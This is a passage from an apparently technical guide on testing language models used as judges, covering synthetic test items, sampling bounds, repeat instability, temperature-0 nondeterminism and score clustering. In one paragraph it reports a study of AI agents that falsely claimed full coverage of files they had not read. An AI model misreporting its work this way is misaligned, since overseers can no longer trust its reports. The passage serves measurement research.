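In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested whether damaged texts lead to the same conclusions as human ratings. Their scorers were automatic metrics, not LLM judges. These programs compare a text with a reference text. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that the two texts share.

In one study, researchers asked a language model to rewrite each reference text at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe fabrication at level 5. For each metric, they measured how consistently its scores fell as the damage increased, and how closely its scores followed human ratings of real outputs. They then correlated the two sets of results across all the metrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metrics rank in the same order on both measures.

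| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on regional knowledge, in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Reading comprehension in English | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| News summaries in English | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, four language pairs | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |

*Agreement between the two rankings of metrics in the experiments by Eigler and colleagues. The range covers three damage-writing models, each with and without examples in the prompt.*

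The last row looks better than it should because one family of metrics, ROUGE, discards Cyrillic letters by default. It therefore fails on Ukrainian text, and any method would rank ROUGE near the bottom.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the damaged texts. On reading comprehension, texts written by Qwen 3 gave correlations of 0.73 and 0.87, while those written by Llama 4 Scout gave 0.30 and 0.21. The wording of the instructions mattered less. Across five versions tested on the Czech questions, the standard deviation of the correlation stayed below 0.06.

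A tester without human ratings cannot tell in advance whether a new task will behave like the regional questions or like translation. Eigler and colleagues accept that finding out may still require a small set of human ratings. Even a perfect correlation would show only that testers can use damaged texts to identify the better of two scorers, not that either scorer is calibrated.

### Mislabelled, too easy or unlike real work

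Critics of synthetic items doubt that the items have the quality they were meant to have. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,200 pairs of conversations, where one conversation in each pair was meant to contain a single flaw. Automated checks removed about a third of the pairs. The researchers then read 120 of the remaining pairs and found problems in 17, such as a second flaw or a flaw that fitted more than one category. These problems were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest. The hard items that best separate good judges from mediocre ones are therefore also the most likely to have a wrong label.

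Ladders can also be faulty. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 146 seven-step ladders to study what language models prefer. GPT-5.5 compared every pair of steps in both presentation orders, and 23 ladders fell short of the required 95% agreement with the intended ranking. Filtering this way is risky in a test of judges, because it also discards sound ladders that the checking model misjudges.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows how much bad items can mislead a careful researcher. Judges chose between a true and a false answer about a text in Turkish or English. The model GLM's selection accuracy was 64% on 500 Turkish items and 96% on English ones, a gap that had already appeared in a first run of 50 items. Ballı found a plausible cause in GLM's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. In a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy was then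 100% on Turkish items written by Gemini instead of DeepSeek, which suggested that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

Ballı then read some of the items and found that none of DeepSeek's false answers were usable. About 81% were polite openings, such as "Of course", cut off after a few words. Another 12% were copies of the true answer, and the rest were fragments. The program limited judges' replies to five tokens, enough to answer "A" or "B", and had applied the same limit when DeepSeek wrote the items. Gemini's items came from separate code without the limit. Once Ballı fixed the error, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid and GLM's accuracy on them rose to 100%. The larger sample contained the same broken items, so it had only made the false finding look more certain.

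Ballı argues that the fault went unnoticed because no program can check whether a model has written a suitable wrong answer. Scripted edits are easier to check. Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences and deliberately made it skip 20. Simply comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 failures and raised no false alarms.

The contrast is less sharp than this demonstration suggests. The same comparison would have caught the 12% of DeepSeek's answers that were copies, and a word count would have exposed the rest, since the false answers averaged two words. A script also guarantees only that the text changed, not that the answer got worse, because shuffling an answer's sentences does no harm if their order doesn't matter.

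Even correctly labelled items may be easier to judge than real work. *RealMath-Eval* compared 224 students' exam answers with 224 solutions that language models wrote in the role of students, and had experts mark both sets. All four judges made more large errors on the real answers. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 29% of the students' answers and 13% of the synthetic ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49% and 43%. The students' mistakes were more varied than the models', which followed a few predictable patterns. Changing the surface style did not close the gap.

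The Harness results are consistent with this. The judges' average errors were between 0.2 and 0.5 points on essays that a model had written to a target score, and between 0.4 and 1.1 points on unedited essays copied from PERSUADE. The checking model had probably removed many of the essays that are hard for models to score.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested whether models recognise contradictions in the material they are given, and found no clear difference between natural and synthetic items. But it had only 27 natural items, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and it tested models that answer questions rather than models acting as judges.

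A failure on verified items is therefore more informative than a pass. A judge that overlooks a missing element in a tidy, synthetic answer will probably overlook it in a student's untidy one, but a judge that notices it in the synthetic answer may still miss it in the student's.

### Safeguards when making the items

Testers should use scripted edits wherever the question allows it, and compare every edited text with its original. When only a language model can write a convincing item, testers should at least check for copies and unusual lengths.

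Test builders should match the lengths of the items they compare. Usami and colleagues took pairs of better and worse answers from an existing benchmark, and used only those that differed by at most 20 words and 25% in length. The overall length of the items also matters, because a preference found on very short items can reverse on longer ones. When DeepSeek chose between a text with a bullet point and the same text without one in Ballı's Turkish data, it picked the bulleted version 43% of the time for texts of one or two words, and 81% of the time for texts of 16 words or more.

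The model that writes the items should not also be a judge. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the items and ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 barely changed. If testers have no separate model to write the items, they can measure the effect by having several models write items and each judge score all of them. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) does this with models from three companies.

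In pairwise tests, an inserted error can be too easy to find if the two texts are otherwise identical, because the judge only has to look for the difference. Tang and colleagues avoided this by writing the two conversations separately, on the same topic and with the same kind of difficulty. This gives them less control, since the conversations may differ in other ways.

Finally, a person should read a sample. Ballı recommends 15 to 20 items for each combination of writing model, language and prompt. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that a sample of n items contains no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 30% are faulty, 13 items give a 99% chance of including at least one. When 5% are faulty, it takes 90 items, and a sample of 20 would contain no faulty items 36% of the time. Reading 20 items is therefore likely to reveal a broken program, but it can easily miss occasional wrong labels.

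### Running the test

Testers should mix the different kinds of item in random order. If the judge scored all the clones on Monday and all the ladders on Tuesday, an overnight change to the hosting service could look like a difference between clones and ladders. In their main study, Usami and colleagues spread the items over twelve time blocks and fixed the schedule before the first request. In pairwise tests, testers also need to vary which answer comes first.

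The judge should score each item in a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier items. Otherwise, its previous scores remain in the text it reads and can influence the next one. The request should also reveal nothing about the edit. *Eval-Pair Matrix* gives its judges the question, the answer and the source passages, but does not tell them which fact the testers altered.

Testers should fix the rules for analysing the results in advance, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can pick rules that the judge passes. Usami and colleagues decided beforehand what failure rate to accept on clones, and that a tie would count as a failure when one answer was known to be better. They also decided to give no result for a judge if the parser rejected more than 1% of its replies. One model, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks that the parser did not accept.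 Usami and colleagues gave no result for it rather than strip the marks, which would have changed the judge configuration.

The unit of analysis should be the item, not the call. Suppose a judge always fails on 5% of items and never on the others. If a tester scores ten items ten times each, there is a 60% chance that the ten include none the judge fails on, and all 100 calls look perfect. If the tester scores 100 different items once each, the chance of a perfect result falls to 0.6%. Repeats are necessary for measuring instability, but a tester learns little from them about items outside the test. Usami and colleagues therefore averaged the results for each item first, then estimated the uncertainty from the differences between items.

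### How many items are enough

In their main study, Usami and colleagues gave each judge clones of 102 different answers, and the judges made no mistakes. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 102 items is (1 − p)¹⁰². This chance is 5% when p is 2.9%:

(1 − 0.029)¹⁰² ≈ 0.05

A judge with a failure rate above 2.9% would pass all 102 items less than 5% of the time, so 2.9% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, 3 divided by the number of items gives nearly the same bound.

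| Items tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 102 | 2.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 485 | 0.6% |

*One-sided 95% upper bounds.*

With ten items, as in most of the Harness tests, even a perfect result is compatible with a judge that fails a quarter of the time. A few failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate considerably. In a later run on the same 102 items, one judge failed twice, an observed rate of 2%, but the upper bound was 6%, so Usami and colleagues could not confirm that the true rate was below their 5% limit.

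The calculation assumes that the items are independent and that each has the same chance of exposing a failure. Ten versions of one question are not independent, so they do not count as ten items. The bound also applies only to items like those in the test.

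## Instability: the same item gets different scores

Instability is the easiest fault to test for. The tester sends the same request several times and compares the scores, without needing to know the correct scores. But researchers use "consistency" for four different comparisons, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

| Comparison | What changes between scores | Where a difference can come from |
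|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats, close together | Nothing under the tester's control | Random sampling and the hosting service |
| The same request on different days | The date | The same sources, plus changes by the provider |
| Reworded prompts | The wording of the instructions | The same sources, plus sensitivity to wording |
| Different judges | The model | The same sources, plus lasting differences between models |

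*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured how much scores varied when one judge repeated its scoring and when different judges scored the same outputs. GPT-4o Mini scored samples of 200 outputs ten times each on several criteria, from 0 to 1. Its scores for the same output typically had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. When three models from different companies scored the same outputs, the standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times as large. Part of the gap came from a lasting difference in strictness, which repeated scoring by GPT-4o Mini alone would not have revealed. GPT-4o Mini accepted an answer as faithful to its source only if the source stated the link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 also accepted reasonable inferences.

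### Measures for repeats

Suppose a judge scores each item k times. The within-item standard deviation gives the typical spread of those scores in points:

variance for one item = sum of (score − item's average)² / (k − 1)

within-item standard deviation = √(average of these variances over all items)

In the running example, the variances for the five answers are 0.667, 0, 0.333, 0 and 0.333. Their average is 0.267, so the within-item standard deviation is 0.52. A single score will usually lie within about one point of the judge's average over many repeats.

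Two other measures count matches and also work for verdicts such as "harmful" or "first answer better":

share equal to the most common score = repeats with that score / k

exact agreement = pairs of repeats that match / all pairs of repeats

The weakest answer in the example received scores of 5, 5, 6 and 4. Half of these equal the most common score, but only one of the six possible pairs matches. Across all five answers, the share of scores equal to the most common one averages 70%, and the share of matching pairs averages 57%.

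Published "flip rates" are not always comparable because researchers define the term differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict, while Ayyagari uses the share of pairs of repeats that differ from each other. If a judge picks the first answer nine times and the second answer once, the flip rate is 10% by Yagubyan's definition (1 of 10 repeats) and 20% by Ayyagari's (9 of 45 pairs).

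Raw agreement also flatters a judge that gives nearly everything the same label. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

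The observed disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same item. The expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the set, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example with two labels, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05.

The tester has to choose how to measure a difference. For labels, every mismatch counts the same. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, which counts a three-point gap nine times as much as a one-point gap. Most mismatches in the running example are by a single point, so alpha is 0.43 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.85 with squared differences. By the convention that Dalerci and colleagues cite, values above 0.67 are acceptable and values above 0.80 are good.

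The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability directly, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

The noise variance is the average within-item variance, 0.267. The five items' average scores have a variance of 1.825, but a little of that is noise left over after averaging four repeats. Subtracting 0.267/4 leaves an item variance of 1.758. The ICC for a single score is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and noise variances, 1.758/2.025, or 0.87.

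An average of several repeats is more dependable than one score. Its reliability is:

reliability of an average of k repeats = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

In the running example, the formula gives 0.96 for four repeats. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for one score and 0.937 for the average of five, which is the value the formula predicts from 0.748.

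The judge in the running example would pass most reliability checks, even though it gives a 7 to an answer that deserves a 4. A tester needs items of known quality to find the judge's leniency and compression.

Like KR-20, the ICC depends on how much the items differ. In the example, removing the weakest answer lowers the ICC from 0.87 to 0.69, even though that answer had the least stable scores. A tester who reports an ICC should therefore also report the within-item standard deviation.

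### How stable real judges are

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times on the same items, with identical prompts and settings.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary consistent with its source? (SummaC) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Which conversation is better, or is it a tie? (MT-Bench) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

*Krippendorff's alpha across three runs, from Haldar and Hockenmaier.*

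No model reached 0.80 on either task. Qwen3, the most stable of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the MT-Bench conversations. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly stable on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models were unstable on fluency. Alpha can also be low because the items hardly differ on a criterion, so the fluency result does not prove that the scores moved by many points.

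Adding more runs, up to ten in early trials, did not noticeably change alpha. Alpha describes the reliability of a single score, so extra runs should make the estimate more precise but not higher.

Some newer judges are much steadier. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 reports by AI agents that had not read all the files they were meant to check. The judge decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. Over eight repeats, all the verdicts matched for 91.1% of the reports, and on average 97.7% of a report's verdicts matched its most common one. The remaining disagreement was concentrated on the distinction that the study's main result depends on, but the reported rates moved by less than one percentage point.

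Newer models are not always stable. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a tester has to measure each judge separately.

An average flip rate also doesn't show which items the changes occur on. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, but its verdict ever changed on only about one in eight items. On those items, roughly 40% of pairs of repeats disagreed. Ayyagari recommends reporting both the share of items whose verdict ever changes and the flip rate among them. That share rises with the number of repeats, so it is comparable only between judges run the same number of times.

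This instability matters more for a student's score on a single essay than for a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of items, so most of the noise cancels out. When Gemini was the judge, the same chatbots made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and the membership of their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between two runs.

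### How many repeats are needed

The standard error of the average of k repeated numerical scores is the within-item standard deviation divided by √k. Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1-mini score 58 answers 50 times each from 1 to 10, and found a within-item standard deviation of 0.60. A single score therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. Averaging six scores reduces the margin to about half a point.

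A tester can also use the formula for averages to calculate how many repeats a target reliability requires. Yagubyan's ICCs for single scores were 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so GPT-4o mini needs seven repeats to reach 0.90 and GPT-4.1-mini needs three. These ICCs would probably be higher on a more varied set, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similarly good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

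Verdicts are harder to stabilise than scores. In Yagubyan's main experiment, each judge compared the two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one, but the differences were concentrated on a few questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and the maximum was 56%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the differences may come from a preference for one position rather than from random sampling.

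Yagubyan then drew smaller samples of the trials to see how often their majority verdict matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

*Repeats needed to recover the 50-trial majority, from Yagubyan.*

The study's abstract recommends 15 repeats for difficult questions as if they gave a 95% match, but 15 is the figure for 90%.

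Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts and gives the more likely one with probability p on each independent repeat. The number of repeats needed for a 95% chance that the majority verdict is the more likely one rises steeply as p approaches one half, which is why difficult questions need so many repeats.

| Chance of the preferred verdict on one repeat | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
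| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | About 15 |
| 60% | About 65 |
| 55% | About 270 |

Running the same number of repeats on every item wastes money on clear cases and still fails to settle close ones. Yagubyan suggests five to ten repeats for every item, followed by 20 to 50 for the items that remain uncertain. If the verdict is still close to an even split after that, recording the split is more informative than naming a winner.

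Yagubyan also calls the minority verdicts "incorrect outcomes" and estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 of them. But the majority shows only which answer the judge usually prefers, and if that answer is the worse one, the minority verdicts are correct.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still change slightly between requests, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

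A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, and their order can depend on how many requests the server handles together (the batch size). Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that variable server load makes results vary for nearly all hosted models, whatever kind of processor they run on. It rejects the older explanation that results vary because parallel parts of a processor finish in an unpredictable order.

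The rounding differences are tiny, and the most probable token usually stays the same. But if "7" and "8" are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The same can happen to any word in the analysis that comes before the score.

Lowering the temperature removes much of the variation. In Yagubyan's tests, temperature 0 reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Dalerci and colleagues also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random sampling, and still saw GPT-4o Mini's scores vary.

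Low variation at temperature 0 can also be misleading. A judge that gives "7" a probability of 51% and "8" a probability of 49% will return a 7 almost every time, and so will a judge that gives "7" a probability of 99%. Repeats at temperature 1 would distinguish the two judges. A hosting service may also return a stored reply to a repeated request, which makes a judge look more stable than it is. Ayyagari did not rule this out, so the true flip rates may be higher than reported. A tester can prevent it by adding a meaningless random string to each request, but then the requests are no longer strictly identical.

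### The Sheffield audit

The most demanding test of a judge's stability comes from *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), which set out to study whether a language model can tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer will be right. The project was preregistered, with methods and pass marks fixed in advance. The judge never passed the stability checks required before the main study could begin.

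One model wrote four solutions to each arithmetic problem. A judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, read the first quarter, half, three-quarters or all of each solution, then answered "A" or "B" to indicate whether the final answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang scored each solution by the probabilities of the two letters and ranked the four by score.

In an early version, "A" always had the same meaning within a run. When the researchers repeated the test with the meanings of the letters reversed, the rankings tended to reverse too, with a median rank correlation of −0.63. The choice of letter affected the judge's answers about as much as the solutions did. The researchers therefore asked each question twice, swapping the meanings the second time, and averaged the two results on a log-odds scale.

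The revised judge then failed the first main check. Repeated rankings within the same session had a median correlation of 0.40, below the required 0.90, and 29 of the 31 usable groups of solutions missed that threshold. But the individual scores were very stable, with probabilities typically changing by 0.007 between repeats, well within the limit of 0.03.

The rankings changed because, in about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, and the judge gave them nearly identical scores. The smallest gap between two scores in a group had a median of 0.0000000003, so even very small changes in the scores were enough to reorder the solutions.

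For the second check, the judge ranked ten solutions in one reply. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 requests, identical to the last byte, and only 78 returned the same ranking, short of the required 99. All the requests had gone through without errors, and the technical details the provider returned with each reply had not changed, so a user would have found no warning in the records.

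This failure looks less severe on other measures. The strict measure counts a ranking of ten solutions as a failure if any of its 45 pairs changes order, but half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by two adjacent solutions swapping places. The judge chose the same best solution in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. Zhu and Zhang kept the strict measure because they had chosen it in advance, but they advise others to match the measure to the use. For example, someone who needs only the best solution should test whether that choice stays the same.

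The audit traced the failures to three causes: a bias toward one answer letter, solutions too similar for the judge to tell apart, and hosted models that respond differently to identical requests. The researchers then looked for ways to work around the third.

The 100 ranking requests were sent in five sessions on each of two days. Median agreement was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between days. A further test over five days gave 0.815 within a day and 0.810 between days. The judge was about as unstable within one afternoon as it was overnight, so the original next-day failure did not come from an overnight change. Agreement fell to 0.78 on one of the five days, and nothing in the records beforehand had distinguished that day from the others.

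**Changing provider.** The same requests gave median same-day agreement of 0.88 at DeepSeek, 0.85 at OpenAI, 0.78 at Qwen and 0.74 at Mistral. None of the four came near 0.99. Each provider ran its own model, so the test cannot separate the effect of the hosting service from that of the model. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the version of their system, but DeepSeek's stayed the same even though 12% of its repeated rankings changed.

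The researchers ran an open model on their own processor, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Leaving out malformed replies, 98.7% of the rankings matched when the server was otherwise idle. With eight other streams of requests running, only 89.3% matched, so the rankings disagreed about as often as at the better commercial services. Heavy load can therefore cause this much instability, but the test does not prove that it is the cause at the four providers.

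The audit's detailed findings come from one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their design produced the near-identical solutions. They also set both pass marks without first measuring what a judge could achieve. The 0.40 is therefore a poor guide to how other judges will perform. The results from repeating identical requests are more widely relevant, because many users rely on the same kind of hosted service.

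### What the remedies can remove

The model of a single score separates noise, which differs between repeats, from errors that the judge makes every time. Each remedy addresses only some of these sources of error.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeats | Noise | Every error that the judge repeats |
| Averaging over several criteria | Noise, and errors limited to one criterion | Errors that affect all the criteria |
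| Varying the prompt | Noise, and errors that depend on the wording | Errors that occur under every wording |

**Averaging repeats** divides the noise variance by the number of repeats. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, the majority verdict of three runs agreed better with human labels than a typical single run. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling makes a judge less accurate, but their evidence is weak because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs.

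Averaging repeated answers cannot separate items that the judge does not distinguish. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 500 answers per measurement for their near-identical solutions, which would have taken 748,000 calls. The median correlation between repeated rankings rose only to 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated studies met the required 0.90. Averaging worked much better for the rankings of ten, where the main problem was noise from the hosting service. In another simulation, combining five rankings into one raised agreement between repeats from about 0.80 to 0.98.

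When ties are allowed, a majority vote can hide a judge's preference. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers ten times, choosing the first four times, the second once and a tie five times. The most common verdict is a tie, although the judge chose the first answer four times as often as the second. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the majority vote with a statistical model of the counts of all three verdicts.

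The tester should also set the number of repeats in advance and keep every result, because repeating a request only until two scores agree can make unstable scores look consistent.

**Averaging over several criteria** is an alternative to asking for one overall score. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, an online post, suggests having a model draw up a dozen or two criteria, scoring each from 1 to 10 in a separate call and averaging the scores. If the noise in the criterion scores is independent, averaging sixteen of them cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter of that of a single score. Averaging sixteen repeats of one overall score would reduce noise by the same factor with as many calls, so the method is worth using only if it has some other advantage.

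That advantage could be accuracy, if the criteria cover the important aspects of the work. But *Making LLM Graders Consistent* points out that even fairly arbitrary criteria give stable averages, so stability is not evidence that the criteria are good. RAND's comparison of grading methods found that splitting a rubric into criteria was consistently less accurate than simpler approaches. Having many criteria doesn't guarantee stability either. The mission plans that del Campo and colleagues tested had 26 yes-or-no criteria, and the ICC of a single total was still only 0.748.

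**Varying the prompt** can reveal sensitivity to wording, which repeating the same prompt cannot. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and compared the majority verdicts after 20 trials with each. The preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of these were close calls that might have changed even with the same wording.

Suppose the tester uses J wordings and r repeats of each. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average error for an item is:

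shared error variance + wording variance / J + noise variance / (J × r)

The running example has a noise variance of 0.267, and we assume a wording variance of 0.2 for illustration. Averaging four repeats of one prompt divides only the noise variance by four, which leaves 0.2 + 0.067 = 0.267 on top of the shared error. Averaging one score from each of four different prompts divides both variances by four, which leaves 0.05 + 0.067 = 0.117 for the same number of calls. New wordings therefore improve the score more than identical repeats do. Measuring instability still requires identical repeats, because without them the tester can't separate noise from sensitivity to wording.

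Some prompt wordings produce higher scores than others, as happened among Zhang's twelve HarmBench prompts, so every item should get the same prompts, fixed in advance. An average over all twelve would depend less on any one wording, but the average could still be too high or too low.

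## Clustering: scores pile up on a few values

If a judge gave every essay a 7, its scores would match perfectly when repeated, but they wouldn't distinguish good essays from bad ones. Judges rarely give every essay the same score, but they often put most of their scores on a few values. This clustering takes four forms, which can occur together.

| Pattern | What the scores might look like on a scale of 0 to 100 |
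|---|---|
| Few distinct values | Only 35 and 75 |
| Crowding at the top | Nearly all between 85 and 100 |
| Crowding in the middle | Nearly all between 40 and 60 |
| Preference for familiar numbers | Many 70s, 75s and 80s, but hardly any 73s |

*Invented examples.*

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100. Most of their scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers, especially 90 and 95. *CBEval* (2024) found similar clustering at multiples of five in the grades for 1,000 student essays, where the most common score was 65.

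### What a histogram can prove

A histogram shows how often a judge gives each score. A pile-up at 7 and 8 may reflect a flaw in the judge, but even a perfect judge would produce one if most of the essays deserved those scores. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of 2,284 answers the top mark on a scale of 0 to 5. Many of those answers were solutions to mathematics problems with a definite right answer, so much of the pile-up may be deserved.

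A preference for familiar numbers is easier to prove. Unless the rubric awards points in fives, there is no reason for essay quality to cluster at multiples of five, so a histogram of the scores on real items is enough to show the preference.

For the other patterns, the tester needs a quality ladder with the same number of items at each level. A perfect judge would then give each correct score equally often, so any pile-up must come from the judge. In the running example, each of the five correct scores should make up 20% of the scores. Instead, 40% of the judge's scores are 8s, and 70% are 7s or 8s.

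### Measures of clustering

The simplest measure is the number of distinct values the judge uses. It counts a score that appears once the same as one that appears a thousand times, and it tends to rise with the number of items. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. One model's count fell from 37 to about 28 with only a third of the answers.

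The share of the most common value is easy to understand, but it ignores how the judge spreads its other scores. The effective number of values takes them all into account. If p is the share of scores with a given value:

entropy = − sum of p × ln(p)

effective number of values = e^entropy

If a judge uses k values equally often, its effective number of values is k, and uneven use lowers that number. The effective number was 9 to 12 for the 0 to 100 scale in Gondara and colleagues' study, and about 3 to 4 for a scale of 1 to 5. The longer scale therefore offered two to three times as much resolution, although it has about twenty times as many values.

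The tie rate is the share of pairs of items that receive the same score, excluding pairs of identical items, which should tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) measured it for a judge that scored tables a model had extracted from documents. On two benchmarks, 49.1% and 37.5% of pairs tied. The study also measured automatically how closely each table matched the correct one. Even among pairs that clearly differed on that measure, 42.2% and 23.6% tied, so equal quality cannot explain most of the ties.

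For the running example, the measures give the following results.

| Measure | The judge | A perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 6 | 5 |
| Share of the most common value | 40% | 20% |
| Effective number of values | 4.4 | 5 |
| Tie rate | 17.5% | 0% |

*The tie rate compares every score for one answer with every score for each other answer.*

The judge uses more distinct values than a perfect scorer, and its effective number is almost as high as the perfect scorer's. Both figures are misleading because noise spreads scores out, especially for the weakest answer. A judge that ignored the answers and picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would have an effective number of 11.

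Repeated scores let the tester correct for noise. The tester calculates the entropy of each answer's own scores, averages these entropies and raises e to that average. In the example, the average is 0.485, which gives an effective number of 1.6 within a typical answer. Dividing 4.4 by 1.6 gives 2.7, so the judge separates the five levels about as well as a noiseless judge with 2.7 equally used scores. The random judge would get 11/11, or 1, which is correct because it separates nothing. Four repeats tend to understate the noise, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 2.7.

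### Crowding at the top, and ties

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges scored every answer ten times at temperature 0.7, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

The scores were unstable and clustered on a few values. When the steadiest judges scored the same answer repeatedly, 70% to 80% of their scores matched the most common one, compared with only 40% to 50% for the least steady judges. On the ten-point scale, preferred answers often scored above 8, but two of the strongest judges gave rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

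Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the scores are inflated, but the averages do not prove this, because a worse answer can still be good. The ties are stronger evidence of a fault, because the two answers in each pair differed in quality according to GPT-4. On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score in 43% of pairs. The preferred answer scored higher in 50% of pairs (strict accuracy) and at least as high as the other in 93% (tie-tolerant accuracy).

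| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

*Calculated from the strict and tie-tolerant accuracies in Girrbach and colleagues.*

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama benefited. Its correct verdicts rose by 11 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 4. InternLM's correct and wrong verdicts rose by about the same amount, so its new verdicts were no better than chance. Reducing ties therefore helps only if the verdicts that replace them are mostly right.

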